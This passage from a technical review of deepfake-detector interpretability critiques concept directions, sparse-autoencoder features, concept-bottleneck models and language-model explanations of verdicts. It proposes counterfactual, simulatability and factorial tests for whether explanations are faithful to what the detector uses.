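| fake-nose | Nose (0.15) | 0.97 | 1.1 | 91.4 | 60.5 | 10.9 | 3.1 |
| fake-eyes | Skin and eyebrows (0.03) | 1.00 | 8.7 | 70.1 | 64.5 | 55.2 | 11.3 |
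| fake-skin | Skin (0.04) | 0.88 | 3.4 | 66.4 | 5.9 | 75.6 | 4.0 |
| fake-neck | Neck (0.22) | 0.88 | 96.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 97.9 | 98.8 |
| fake-forehead | Hair (0.30) | 0.19 | 99.9 | 100 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 |
| (unnamed) | None | 0.98 real, 0.79 fake | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Vanian and colleagues call the result the detector's "semantic vocabulary". The overlaps are low, but this alone does not refute that description. If a nose fills one cell of a coarse activation map and the direction is active in that cell and three neighbours, the overlap is only 0.25. "Real-nose" would easily pass the 0.04 cutoff that Bau and colleagues used, although the two studies compute their activation maps differently.

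Some of the names are harder to defend. "Fake-forehead" overlaps most with hair, at 0.30, the highest overlap between any direction and any region, though the region map had no category for foreheads. The direction is active in nearly every image, real or fake, and has little effect on the "fake" output, so neither half of its name describes it well. "Real-eyes" and "fake-eyes" both overlap more with eyebrows than with eyes.

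As with "fake-mouth", the name "real-nose" can't mean only that the nose is visible, since the direction is active in 91.8% of genuine images but only 5.4% of DeepFakes images. It could be responding to natural skin texture on the nose, which a decoder might smooth away. Other directions vary with the forging program as much as with the part of the face. "Fake-nose" is common in DeepFakes images and rare in Face2Face images, while "fake-skin" is common in both and rare in FaceSwap images. Vanian and colleagues suggest that some directions capture artifacts of particular programs. The face parts in the names may therefore indicate where a trace appears but not what it is.

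The vocabulary also seems incomplete. No direction with "fake" in its name is active in NeuralTextures images more than three percentage points more often than in genuine ones. The largest difference is in "real-mouth", which is active in 89.4% of genuine images and 71.6% of NeuralTextures images, but the detector hardly uses it. Unless the detector misses most NeuralTextures fakes, it must be relying on how strongly the directions are active, which the percentages don't measure, or on evidence outside the 16 directions.

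The unnamed direction is a reason to interpret the sensitivity scores cautiously. Vanian and colleagues report that it has effects of 0.98 on "real" and 0.79 on "fake", even though it is not active in any image. Shifting the representation along a direction can evidently have a large effect even if that direction's concept detector never finds the concept in an image.

### Changing the verdict from inside

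Vanian and colleagues tested the directions by transplanting them from one image to another. They split each representation into a base, at which all 16 concept detectors are undecided, and a set of coefficients *u* that record how far the image departs from the base along each encoding direction. With the encoding directions in a matrix *S*, they combined the base of a source image with the coefficients of a target image:

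*X*(synthetic) = *X*(base of source) + *S*ᵀ*u*(target).

The detector classified the result and the target the same way in 87.34% of cases. The paper concludes that the concepts are the "primary drivers of the final output".

The figure is hard to interpret without a baseline. About 78% of the test images are fakes, so if the targets were a random sample of the test images, a detector that always answered "fake" would agree about 78% of the time. If half the targets were real, it would agree half the time.

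Random directions would provide a more informative comparison. RCAV as Doumanoglou and colleagues describe it includes a test against random directions, but Vanian and colleagues report no such baseline for the transplants. The representation varies mainly along about 25 dimensions, so almost any 16 directions will capture much of its content. A crude model assumes that the verdict depends on a single direction in a 25-dimensional space, that representations vary equally in all 25 dimensions, and that half the images are fake. Sixteen random directions then capture on average 16/25, or 64%, of the squared length of the verdict's direction. After a transplant along them, the new score has a correlation of about 0.64 with the target's score, and if the scores are normally distributed, the two verdicts agree in about 72% of cases. Even meaningless directions could therefore do much better than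 chance.

The training objective also makes a good transplant result more likely. It favours directions for which the network gives no clear verdict at the base, so whatever determines the verdict should end up in the coefficients. The transplant is therefore partly a test of whether this training succeeded, but it is still useful evidence that the directions jointly capture most of what the verdict depends on.

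Vanian and colleagues also report that adding or removing concepts corrected 99.8% of the detector's errors. They knew the right answer in each case and chose the changes that would move the verdict towards it. If the later layers are roughly linear, a large enough push along any direction not at right angles to their weights will flip the verdict. In their counterfactual experiments, Vanian and colleagues limited each change to values near the extremes found in actual images. This makes the changes more realistic, but several extreme values together may still form a combination that no image produces.

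They traced one of these counterfactuals step by step. They started from an image that the detector classified as fake, removed concepts such as "fake-mouth" and "fake-skin", and added "real-eyes", after which the detector classified it as real. Their stated rule was to intervene only on directions with an effect above 0.9, but the published effects of "fake-skin" and "real-eyes" are 0.88 and 0.84, whereas the unnamed direction would have met that threshold.

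They then repeated the procedure on 20 images, five for each combination of true label and verdict. On average, the detector's output moved towards the opposite of its original verdict. Half of the images had been classified correctly at first, so the same interventions that correct errors also push correct verdicts towards wrong ones. The experiment shows that a researcher can control the verdict through these directions, but the result would have been the same if the directions had different names or none.

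### Is "fake-mouth" a mouth?

The "fake-mouth" direction could plausibly be responding to a blending seam rather than a malformed mouth, since Yermakov and colleagues found that several detectors trained on the same dataset respond strongly to such seams. To test this, a researcher could self-blend only the mouths of genuine faces and measure *w*ᵀ*x* − *b* for "fake-mouth". If the direction becomes active, it can respond without a generated mouth. Repeating the edit on a patch of cheek would show whether the direction also responds to seams outside the mouth, and repeating it on the mouth with a softer edge would show how much the response depends on a hard edge.

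The opposite test changes the mouth and keeps the traces the same. The same software could redraw each mouth twice, once with natural teeth and once with malformed ones, using the same mask and blending. If "fake-mouth" is equally active in both versions, it is responding to the software or the seam. If it is active only for the malformed teeth, the name is close to correct. Shifting the crop to move the mouth out of its usual place would check whether the direction only responds to a position in the image.

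These tests show what activates the direction. To test whether the direction affects the verdict, the researcher could add the seam to the picture, then return "fake-mouth" to its earlier value inside the detector while leaving the rest of the altered representation unchanged. If the fake score falls back, the seam was raising it through this direction. Moving the representation the same distance along a random direction should have much less effect.

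Learning 16 directions from the Xception network as it was before detector training would also help, since some of the division into noses, mouths and hair may come from that network. The method would need to use the original network's outputs or leave out the objective that depends on outputs.

### Sparse features and added artifacts

Sahoo and Junkin (2025), in *The Deepfake Detective*, did make controlled changes to images, though with a different detector. They attached a real/fake classifier to the image encoder of Qwen2-VL-2B, a two-billion-parameter model that processes images and text, and studied 250 genuine faces and 250 fake ones. For each of five layers, they trained a sparse autoencoder with one eighth as many units as the layer, capped at 16,384. Sparse autoencoders usually have more units than the layer. With fewer, the autoencoder may have to combine several features in one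 unit, which makes the units harder to name.

The small number of images is also a problem. Each image yields one activation vector per layer, and 500 vectors span at most 500 dimensions. An autoencoder with 16,384 units can reproduce them in many ways, so training it again might produce different features.

Sahoo and Junkin then took ten faces and added four kinds of artifact at eight strengths:

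- a geometric warp of the face
- lighting on the face that does not match the background
- blur along the edge of the face
- a colour mismatch between the face and the surrounding skin

The correlation between a unit's activation and the strength of the artifact was weaker than 0.2 for more than 80% of the 16,384 units, and stronger than 0.5 for a few hundred. With so many units, some will correlate by chance, and recomputing the correlations with shuffled artifact strengths would show how many.

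One unit in a middle layer responded mainly to strong distortions, and Sahoo and Junkin call it a "warping detector". Another unit's response tracked the amount of blur, and its weights favoured smooth patterns over fine detail, which supports interpreting it as a blur detector. Genuine faces also began to trigger such artifact-sensitive neurons when the artifacts were added, so the neurons were not just responding to some other difference between the genuine and fake collections. "Why Fake?" has no comparable test.

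It is still uncertain whether the "warping detector" responds to the change in a face's shape, which is content, or to a trace left by the software. To warp a picture, the software must compute new pixel values between the old ones, which usually smooths fine detail. Reversing the warp would restore the shape but keep the smoothing, so a unit that responds to the restored picture is probably detecting the smoothing. The lighting change is similarly ambiguous, since a face lit differently from its background is a semantic inconsistency but may also have a visible edge.

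Two further results are less informative. Sahoo and Junkin report that disturbing the encoder's first block changed the output most, with scores of about 50 compared with 12 to 13 for the last block. They infer that early layers hold most of the forensic evidence, but a disturbance in the first block passes through every later one and may grow. They also report that pushing activations along selected features raised detection accuracy, while pushing the other way lowered it. Moving every image towards "fake" should catch more fakes but also misclassify more genuine faces, so separate error rates for the two classes would be more informative than overall accuracy. This test again lacks a comparison with a random direction.

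Some of the study's summary figures are inconsistent. It gives the share of units active for a typical image as 5–15% in one place and 20.8% in another. The general pattern, that a minority of features follow the artifacts, is more credible than any exact number.

### Detectors that must use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the need to name concepts after training. The designer fixes a list of concepts, trains the model to score each one, and makes the verdict depend only on those scores. Tsoumplekas, Vanian and colleagues (2026) built such a model for faces in *DF-CBM*. They used a language model to extract short descriptions of artifacts from the written annotations in three deepfake datasets, merged descriptions with the same meaning, and dropped any concept with fewer than 750 training examples, which left six concepts.

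The language model also assigned each concept to plausible parts of the face, or to boundaries between parts. DF-CBM divides a picture into 256 patches and represents each one with a frozen CLIP encoder. In scoring a concept, it gives patch *i* a weight proportional to

(*p*ᵢ + ε) exp(*r*ᵢ),

where *r*ᵢ measures how well the patch matches the concept, *p*ᵢ is the largest share of the patch that any of the concept's assigned regions covers, and ε is a very small number. Patches outside the assigned regions therefore count for almost nothing. When a map for a mouth concept marks the mouth, this is largely a consequence of the design and not something the model discovered.

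If *c*ₖ is the score for concept *k*, between 0 and 1, the verdict depends on

*z* = Σ *w*ₖ*c*ₖ + *b*.

After training on FaceForensics++, DF-CBM averaged an AUROC of 89.7% on eight unfamiliar forging programs and 87.7% on five other datasets. Two earlier kinds of concept model, trained on the same images, averaged 86.7% and 88.0% on the programs, and 71.0% and 77.3% on the datasets. The best detector without a bottleneck reached 97.8% on the programs. On the four other datasets where both have results, DF-CBM averages 84.8% and ForAda about 93%. Making the verdict readable seems to reduce accuracy, but these detectors differ in much more than the bottleneck. Tsoumplekas and colleagues also tested their model without the bottleneck, and its average on the eight programs fell slightly, to 88.4%.

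The concept scores are less reliable than the verdict. Their average AUROC for single frames was 74.3%, in a test with about 4,500 genuine images and 6,500 fakes that each had at least one of the six concepts. Much of that could come from telling real from fake. Suppose each concept is present in a third of the fakes, and a model gives every fake the same high score for all six concepts and every genuine image a low one. For any one concept, the images without it are the 4,500 genuine ones, which this model always ranks correctly, and about 4,333 fakes, for which it can only guess. Its AUROC would be

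(4,500 + ½ × 4,333) ÷ 8,833 ≈ 75%,

though it cannot distinguish one concept from another. Testing the concept scores on fakes alone would remove this advantage.

Tsoumplekas and colleagues illustrate interventions with two misclassified images, one genuine and one fake. They changed the concept scores one at a time, keeping each change. For the fake, they raised each score to the 99th percentile of its training values, and for the genuine image they lowered each to the 1st. Both verdicts became correct. In this model, the effect of an intervention follows from the formula for *z*. If a concept has a weight of 3 and its score rises from 0.1 to 0.9, *z* rises by 2.4. An analyst can see exactly how each score affects the verdict, which a heat map of an ordinary detector doesn't show.

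The interventions change the scores but not the image, so they do not test whether a score measures the concept it is named after. Training rewards the model for correct verdicts as well as correct concepts, so a score named after a mouth artifact may also carry information about seams or other traces near the mouth. The self-blended images proposed for "fake-mouth" would be just as useful for testing this.

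DF-CBM also cannot show what an ordinary detector learned. Its designers supplied the six concepts, their labels and the facial regions, and made the verdict depend only on the six concept scores. Its accuracy shows that six scores with these names can carry enough information to catch many fakes. A detector trained only on real/fake labels may reach the same verdicts from a seam or a decoder's fingerprint. To find out whether it learned anything similar, a researcher would have to train probes for the six concepts on that detector, using only fakes, and then change the corresponding features in the pictures.

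## Using readable explanations as a test

DF-CBM's concepts came from sentences that people had written about fake faces. Some systems now write such sentences themselves, returning a verdict with a paragraph of reasons, such as a blurry hairline or a shadow on the wrong side. These reasons are easy to read, but they may not describe what the detector responded to. They are still useful because a researcher can edit a cue they name and check whether the verdict changes as it should if the explanation is right.

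### How systems learn to explain a verdict

In *Rethinking Vision-Language Model in Face Forensics*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2025) combined CLIP, a conventional deepfake detector and a language model into a system called M2F2-Det. They first trained the detector on real/fake labels alone. They then froze it and trained a few layers that translate its features into input for the language model. Finally, they fine-tuned the language model as well. The last two stages used DD-VQA, a collection of 14,782 questions and answers about FaceForensics++ faces, annotated by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk.

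The language model learns to reproduce the annotated answers one word at a time. If an answer consists of the words *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, training maximises

Π *p*(*x*ᵢ | *V*, *F*, *Q*, *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where *V* stands for CLIP's description of the picture, *F* for the detector's forgery features and *Q* for the question. The detector was already frozen, so this training could not change its fake score. The workers described what looked wrong to them, and they knew nothing about a detector that did not exist yet.

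The text depends partly on the detector. When Guo and colleagues removed *F*, the accuracy of the text's verdicts fell by 10.12%. But *F* may convey little more than that the face is fake, and the language model may then generate the kind of reason the workers usually gave.

*ForgeryGPT* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier system, took its explanations from GPT-4o, which wrote annotations for 76,013 forged images. A further 48,000 dialogues trained the system to name the forged object, the type of forgery and the reasons for suspicion. A separate module marks the suspicious region and passes it to the language model, which itself judges whether the image is forged.

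Many newer systems no longer use the language model to decide whether an image is fake. Dragar, Peer and colleagues (2026), in *Metric-Aligned Group Relative Policy Optimization for Explainable Deepfake Detection*, first trained one model to both classify images and explain the result. It missed 44.8% of the fakes, and 65% of its explanations began with a stock opening suited to a real photograph. They therefore used a group of image networks to classify the images, and gave the language model the answer before prompting it for an explanation. *MSU Team at the Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge 2026* (2026) describes the same arrangement and lists it as a limitation, because the language model never checks the detector's evidence.

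This division improves the verdicts but leaves the explainer with almost no information about the detector. Suppose one detector responds to blending seams and another to a decoder's fingerprint, and both classify the same image as fake. The explainer receives the same picture and the same one-word verdict, so apart from random variation it writes the same explanation. That explanation cannot be faithful to both detectors. Dragar and colleagues acknowledge that if the verdict is wrong, the explainer produces evidence for the wrong answer.

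Some designs give the explainer more than the detector's verdict. FOX, the system in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, also gives its language model evidence derived from the detector. *XAI-Grounded Explanation Generation for Speech Deepfake Detection* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for speech, using an attribution method to identify which parts of the recording contributed to the verdict. This should help the explainer describe the right part of the recording. As with a heat map, though, the explainer still has to guess what the detector responded to there.

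### Why matching a human description is not enough

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a reader, and faithful if it reports what caused the detector's verdict. Most published scores measure plausibility. Guo and colleagues used five standard measures of text similarity, including BLEU and ROUGE, to compare generated answers with the workers' answers. If a worker wrote "the hairline is blurry" and the system writes the same, the system gets a perfect score even if the detector responded to a checkerboard pattern across the whole image. A system that correctly reported the checkerboard would score close to zero.

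A recent competition tried to measure explanations more carefully. Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Deepfake Detection Challenge*, asked teams to label 200,000 images and explain each label, once for experts and once for general readers. They noticed that an explanation can resemble the reference text while blaming the wrong object. They therefore had a language model extract the objects and the evidence from both texts and check each item against the other text. If *P* is the share of the submitted items that the reference supports, and *R* the share of the reference's items that the submission covers, the score for an image is

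2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*).

The five finalists scored between 0.92 and 0.95 for their verdicts but, on a similar scale, only between 0.34 and 0.42 for their evidence. The team with the least accurate verdicts had the second-best evidence score. Narang and colleagues conclude that detecting a fake and explaining it are separate abilities. However, the evidence scores do not show whether the explanations were faithful, because both of the texts being compared describe the picture and the score uses no information about the detector.

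Dragar and colleagues had the explainer write several versions of each explanation and reinforced those that most resembled the reference. On 10,000 test images, this training raised similarity to the references from 0.686 to 0.712 and the evidence score from 0.259 to 0.296. The scores rose even though the detector and its verdicts did not change and the explainer learned nothing new about the detector. *Omni-Fake* (2026) reports the reverse experiment, in which removing the rewards for good explanations substantially lowered the explanation scores but barely affected detection.

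A paper may therefore use the word "faithfulness" without having tested for it. *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* (2026) uses "textual faithfulness" for a score based on how similar two texts are in meaning. *REVEAL* (2025) criticises existing forgery explanations as after-the-fact rationalisations.

Models also seem to produce the language in these explanations partly by default. *Seeing Before Reasoning* (2025) reports that a model gave forensic-sounding answers even when asked only to describe the picture. *Beyond Generation* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models confidently described distortions that were not in the image. Such invented distortions are easy to catch by looking at the picture. An explanation that correctly describes a blurry hairline but has nothing to do with the verdict is harder to catch, because the description matches the picture.

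### Editing the cue that an explanation names

Suppose a system labels a portrait fake because the edge of the jaw is blurred. If the blur caused the verdict, sharpening the edge should lower the fake score, and blurring the jaw in a genuine photograph should raise it. Blurring a similar edge on the collar would show whether the jaw matters or any blurred edge has the same effect. The edited pictures need to go to the detector that gave the verdict. In a system like the one Dragar and colleagues built, the explainer is a separate network, so sending the pictures only to it would not test the detector.

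*EDCT-Bench* (Ding, Vasa and colleagues, 2026) automated this procedure for general vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. The software extracts the cues cited in a model's explanation, uses an image editor to change one, checks that the change stayed in the right place, and asks the question again. One model's explanation cited strings as the cue that identified a racket. After the editor replaced the strings with a solid surface, the model gave the same answer and still cited strings.

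A model passes if both its new answer and its new explanation fit the edited picture. On 300 questions about everyday scenes, driving and spatial relations, the best of six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 0.60 out of 1, and the others scored between 0.44 and 0.57. A language model judged the responses, and it agreed with two human annotators in 83 of the 88 cases where the annotators agreed with each other. But using a different language model as judge lowered Gemini's score to 0.54, so the exact figures are not very firm.

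If removing a feature leaves the answer unchanged, Ding and colleagues do not count this as a failure when the remaining evidence supports the answer. For example, a car without headlights is still recognisable by its tyres and windscreen. Similarly, sharpening a blurred jaw may leave a forgery detector's fake score at 99% because the decoder's trace is still there, even if the detector also uses the blur. Adding the blur to a genuine photograph is a better test, because the photograph contains no other evidence of forgery that could hide the blur's effect.

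*Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) measures something more gradual. Its tests remove an object from a picture and ask whether models mention that object more often when its removal matters more. If *p*ₖ and *p*′ₖ are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit, the shift is

½ Σ |*p*ₖ − *p*′ₖ|.

For a detector with only two possible verdicts, the shift is the change in the probability it assigns to "fake". The faithfulness score is the correlation between the shift and whether the explanation mentions the object. Across eight models, the score averaged 0.30 on one dataset and 0.26 on the other when the models answered before explaining, and 0.20 and 0.13 when they reasoned before answering.

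The correlations are positive, so the explanations carry some information about what affected the answers, but not much. The effect of the order is surprising because REVEAL and similar systems have the model give its evidence before its verdict, partly to make the explanation more faithful. These results come from general models rather than forgery detectors, but they suggest that putting the reasons first is not enough to do this.

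The same study includes a control that is even more important for forgery research. The researchers gave 500 pictures to the image editor with instructions to change nothing. When one model answered before explaining, the average shift was 0.035 after this empty edit and 0.096 after an object was removed, so more than a third of the apparent effect may have come from the editing software. When the model reasoned first, the figures were 0.079 and 0.138, which raises that possible share to over half. These models were answering ordinary questions about pictures. A forgery detector is designed to detect such software, so it would probably react much more strongly.

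### Explaining a detector by matching images

Researchers can also propose their own explanation and test what follows from it. *Explaining Deepfake Detection by Analysing Image Matching* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from the group behind the identity leakage study, proposes and tests three hypotheses: detectors rely on regions of a swapped face that match neither the source image nor the target image it was made from; they learn to find these regions because the training set includes the real images behind each fake; and video compression disrupts this evidence.

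To test the first idea, they trained two more networks, one to identify the source person in each fake and the other to identify the target person. They divided each image into a grid and used Shapley values to measure how much each square contributed to each network's output. A square's Shapley value is the average change in output when that square is revealed, taken over every order in which the squares could be revealed. If revealing the mouth alone raises a score by 1, the cheek alone by 0 and both together by 4, the mouth's value is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 and the cheek's is (3 + 0)/2 = 1.5.

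They marked the squares that mattered most for recognising either person, and computed

*Q* = (detector's average credit for the unmarked squares) − (its average credit for the marked squares).

*Q* was positive for five detectors on five forging programs, except that Xception had a negative value on FaceShifter, which was absent from its training data. The detectors' evidence therefore lies mostly in squares that contain little information about the person's identity. This is in slight tension with the group's claim that identity misleads detectors, but both could be true if a detector encodes identity and hardly uses it on familiar data.

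The test of the second idea used two small training sets of equal size, each covering only 40 people. The real images in one set were the sources and targets of the fakes, while those in the other were unrelated to the fakes. The table gives the AUROC of a ResNet-18 detector on whole videos.

| Forging program | All of FaceForensics++ | Matching real images | Unrelated real images |
|---|---|---|---|
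| FaceSwap | 100% | 99.9% | 75.4% |
| Face2Face | 99.4% | 99.3% | 85.7% |
| FaceShifter | 100% | 99.8% | 93.0% |
| DeepFakes | 100% | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| NeuralTextures | 98.9% | 98.7% | 76.6% |

A detector trained on matching real and fake images of 40 people did as well as one trained on the full dataset. When the real and fake images were unrelated, they showed different people in different rooms, and the detector apparently learned some of those differences instead of the signs of forgery. This is some of the better evidence that detectors use content when it predicts the label, although different videos also differ in camera and compression, which are traces rather than content. Later paired-training experiments by Yermakov and colleagues agree with this result.

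The result for compression also fits the prediction. Dong and colleagues compared each detector's maps of credited squares for raw and compressed versions of the same frames. The similarity was between −0.15 and 0.17 for the detectors, where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated, and between 0.71 and 0.76 for the networks that recognised people. Compression barely changes what a picture shows, so the detectors' low similarity suggests that they relied mainly on traces. However, if a detector hardly responds to the compressed frames, its maps of them may be mostly noise.

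Each of these tests could have contradicted the explanation, so the study is a good example to follow. But the explanation itself is quite vague. The squares that the paper calls "visual concepts" show only where the evidence is, like a heat map, and the researchers did not edit any particular cue. The Shapley calculation also fills hidden squares with zeros, which adds new seams, as deletion tests do.

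### Asking people to predict the verdict

Simulatability is how well people can predict a model's output after reading explanations of it. Simulatability tests do not require an explanation to match a human description, because they score predictions against the detector's actual output, however odd it may seem to a reader.

In such a test, one group of readers studies images with the detector's verdicts and explanations, then predicts its verdicts on new images or edited versions of the old ones. A second group gets the same images and verdicts without explanations, and a third gets them with explanations taken from other images. The researcher should swap explanations only between images with the same verdict, so that an explanation of a "real" verdict never accompanies a "fake" one.

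In a hypothetical test, readers predict 61% of the verdicts correctly with no explanations, 64% with shuffled explanations, and 79% with the matching ones. The 3-point gain from shuffled explanations could come from any forensic-sounding text, perhaps because it makes people look more carefully. The further 15 points come from something specific to the matching explanations.

The choice of images matters a great deal. If a detector is right 95% of the time, and a reader who knows nothing about it can tell real from fake 80% of the time, they will agree on

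0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 77%

of the images, provided that their mistakes are unrelated. The reader appears to understand the detector but is only judging the pictures. Including as many images that the detector gets wrong as images that it gets right would bring this reader's score down to 50%.

Edited images also help to separate cues that usually occur together. Suppose over-smooth mouths and seams appear in the same fakes, but the detector responds only to the seams. An explanation that cites the smooth mouths will still help people predict the verdicts on those fakes, but their predictions will fail on images edited to have only one of the two cues. When an explanation doesn't help people predict the verdicts, the result is harder to interpret, because an explanation in terms of spectral peaks could be entirely faithful and still useless to most readers.

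Human evaluations of forgery explanations have tended to collect opinions. The ten experts in *Omni-Fake* rated explanations for factual correctness and for usefulness to non-experts. The raters in *Rethinking VLMs for Image Forgery Detection and Localization* chose which of two systems they preferred. Neither result shows whether a reader could predict the detector's next verdict from its explanations. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* warns that people sometimes prefer explanations that convey little about a model's behaviour, so such ratings may even be misleading. For forgery detectors, simulatability has mostly been proposed as a test and has so far produced little evidence.

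### A factorial test

Written explanations often cite semantic inconsistencies. The competition's organisers want evidence such as unnatural shadows, mismatched lighting and implausible geometry. A researcher can test whether a detector responds to these inconsistencies by varying them independently of the trace, which gives four kinds of picture. The table uses invented numbers to show how often two imaginary detectors label each kind fake.

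| Detector | Trace, consistent | Trace, inconsistent | No trace, consistent | No trace, inconsistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96% | 95% | 4% | 5% |
| B | 90% | 97% | 6% | 48% |

The effect of the trace is the average difference it makes to consistent and inconsistent pictures. For detector A it is

[(96 − 4) + (95 − 5)] ÷ 2 = 91 points,

and the effect of inconsistency is

[(95 − 96) + (5 − 4)] ÷ 2 = 0 points.

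For detector B, the trace effect is [(90 − 6) + (97 − 48)] ÷ 2 = 66.5 points, and the inconsistency effect is [(97 − 90) + (48 − 6)] ÷ 2 = 24.5 points.

Suppose both detectors flag a generated picture with a wrong shadow, and an explainer writes that the shadow falls on the wrong side. This explanation describes the picture correctly, but it is unfaithful to detector A, which would have given the same verdict if the shadow had been correct. It is partly faithful to detector B, because the shadow contributed to that verdict, though less than the trace did.

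The individual rates should appear alongside the averages. In detector B, inconsistency adds 42 points when there is no trace but only 7 when there is one, partly because a rate of 90% cannot rise much further. Log-odds, the logarithm of the fake rate divided by the real rate, do not have this ceiling. On that scale, inconsistency adds 2.7 without a trace and 1.3 with one, so it still matters about twice as much when the trace is missing. An average can also hide opposite effects. If inconsistency raised the fake rate by 30 points in one row and lowered it by 30 in the other, the average effect would be zero even though the detector was sensitive to it.

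A measured effect of zero always has some uncertainty. With 200 separate pictures of each kind, the standard error of detector A's inconsistency effect is about 1.5 points. The experiment would therefore rule out an effect much larger than 3 points, but not one of 1 point. Using the same scenes in all four conditions usually makes the comparison more precise.

### Making inconsistent pictures without adding traces

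Pictures with a semantic inconsistency but no traces of editing software are the hardest to produce. One way to make them is to build the odd scene and photograph it.

For example, a photographer can place a vase so far in front of a backdrop that its real shadow falls outside the frame, then paint a shadow on the backdrop. She photographs all four combinations of the lamp on the left or right and the painted shadow on the left or right. Two of the photographs look consistent and two do not. Each lamp position and each shadow position occurs once in each pair, so a detector that merely associates left-hand shadows with fakes will show no inconsistency effect.

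The same method works for faces. A sitter can wear a hoop in one ear and a stud in the other, contact lenses of two different colours, or strange false teeth made with a dentist's mould. The photographs are all genuine, but the test measures only whether the detector responds to the apparent inconsistency, not whether its verdict is right.

To add the trace, the researcher passes copies of all the photographs through the same generator's autoencoder, as Nebioglu and colleagues did, which leaves the scene almost unchanged. She then crops, resizes and saves every picture in the same way, including those that skipped the autoencoder. The rows then differ in processing only by the trace, and consistent and inconsistent pictures in the same row receive identical processing.

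The pictures should pass two checks before the detector is tested on them. First, people should be able to say which ones look wrong, since missing an inconsistency that nobody notices would hardly count as a failure. Second, a classifier that uses only small patches, like the one Chai and colleagues built, should be unable to separate consistent from inconsistent photographs. If it can, the two sets probably differ in some local property, such as the darkness of the painted shadow.

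When a scene is too difficult to stage, such as a crowd in which one person has no reflection, the researcher can use the same software to redraw the region both correctly and incorrectly, as in the test proposed for "fake-mouth". Both versions then contain editing traces, so the experiment lacks its trace-free half. For detector B, inconsistency made a difference of 42 points in pictures without traces but only 7 in pictures with them, so testing a detector like B on edited pictures alone could easily miss most of what it can do.

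### Content without a name

A detector might also use content that no human concept describes. *ForenX* (2025) notes that detection models and people analyse forgeries in significantly different ways, and addresses this by training on human annotations. This training may produce explanations people like, but it would also hide any cue the annotators had no word for, because the system can only offer the nearest available phrase.

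Looking for such content requires many scenes, each photographed several times from slightly different angles with the same camera and processing. The variation in the detector's raw score *s* then splits into two parts,

Var(*s*) = Var(E[*s* | scene]) + E[Var(*s* | scene)].

The first part is the variation between scenes, and the second is the variation among photographs of the same scene. Suppose the first part is 40% of the total, and a long list of named properties, such as the objects present, the lighting and the framing, can predict only 10% of the total (these figures are also invented). The remaining 30% depends on the scene in some way that the named properties do not capture.

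That remainder could also reflect differences in texture or compression. Before calling it content, the researcher should measure how much of it can be predicted from simple image statistics, like those in Asperti's study of paintings. If a large part cannot be predicted this way and persists for the same scene when the camera moves, the detector is probably using a property of the scene that people have not named. Readers would then do badly on a simulatability test no matter how well the explanations were written.

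The table lists the main outcomes of these tests and the claim each supports. Only the first two rows include results from probes and heat maps alone.

| Outcome | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A well-controlled probe can read the content, but changing the content does not change the verdict | The detector encodes the content, with no sign that it uses it on these images |
| A heat map marks the region an explanation mentions | Something in that region may matter, which could be a trace or content |
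| An explanation matches what people wrote about the image | The explanation is plausible |
| Adding the named cue to genuine photographs has no more effect than an empty edit | The explanation is probably unfaithful |
| Readers predict verdicts on edited images better with the right explanations than with shuffled ones | The explanations carry real information about the detector |
| Traces change the verdict, but content and inconsistency do not (detector A) | The detector uses traces, and any use of the tested content is too small to measure |
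| Changing the content changes the verdict, whether or not the parts fit together | The detector uses content, perhaps as a shortcut, without recognising inconsistency |
| Inconsistent pictures get more "fake" verdicts than consistent ones made from the same parts, even without traces (detector B) | The detector recognises this kind of inconsistency |
| Inconsistency matters only when a trace is present | The detector may combine the two, or the trace may differ between the consistent and inconsistent pictures |
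| Scores depend reliably on the scene, but neither named properties nor simple image statistics predict them | The detector probably uses content that no available human concept fits |
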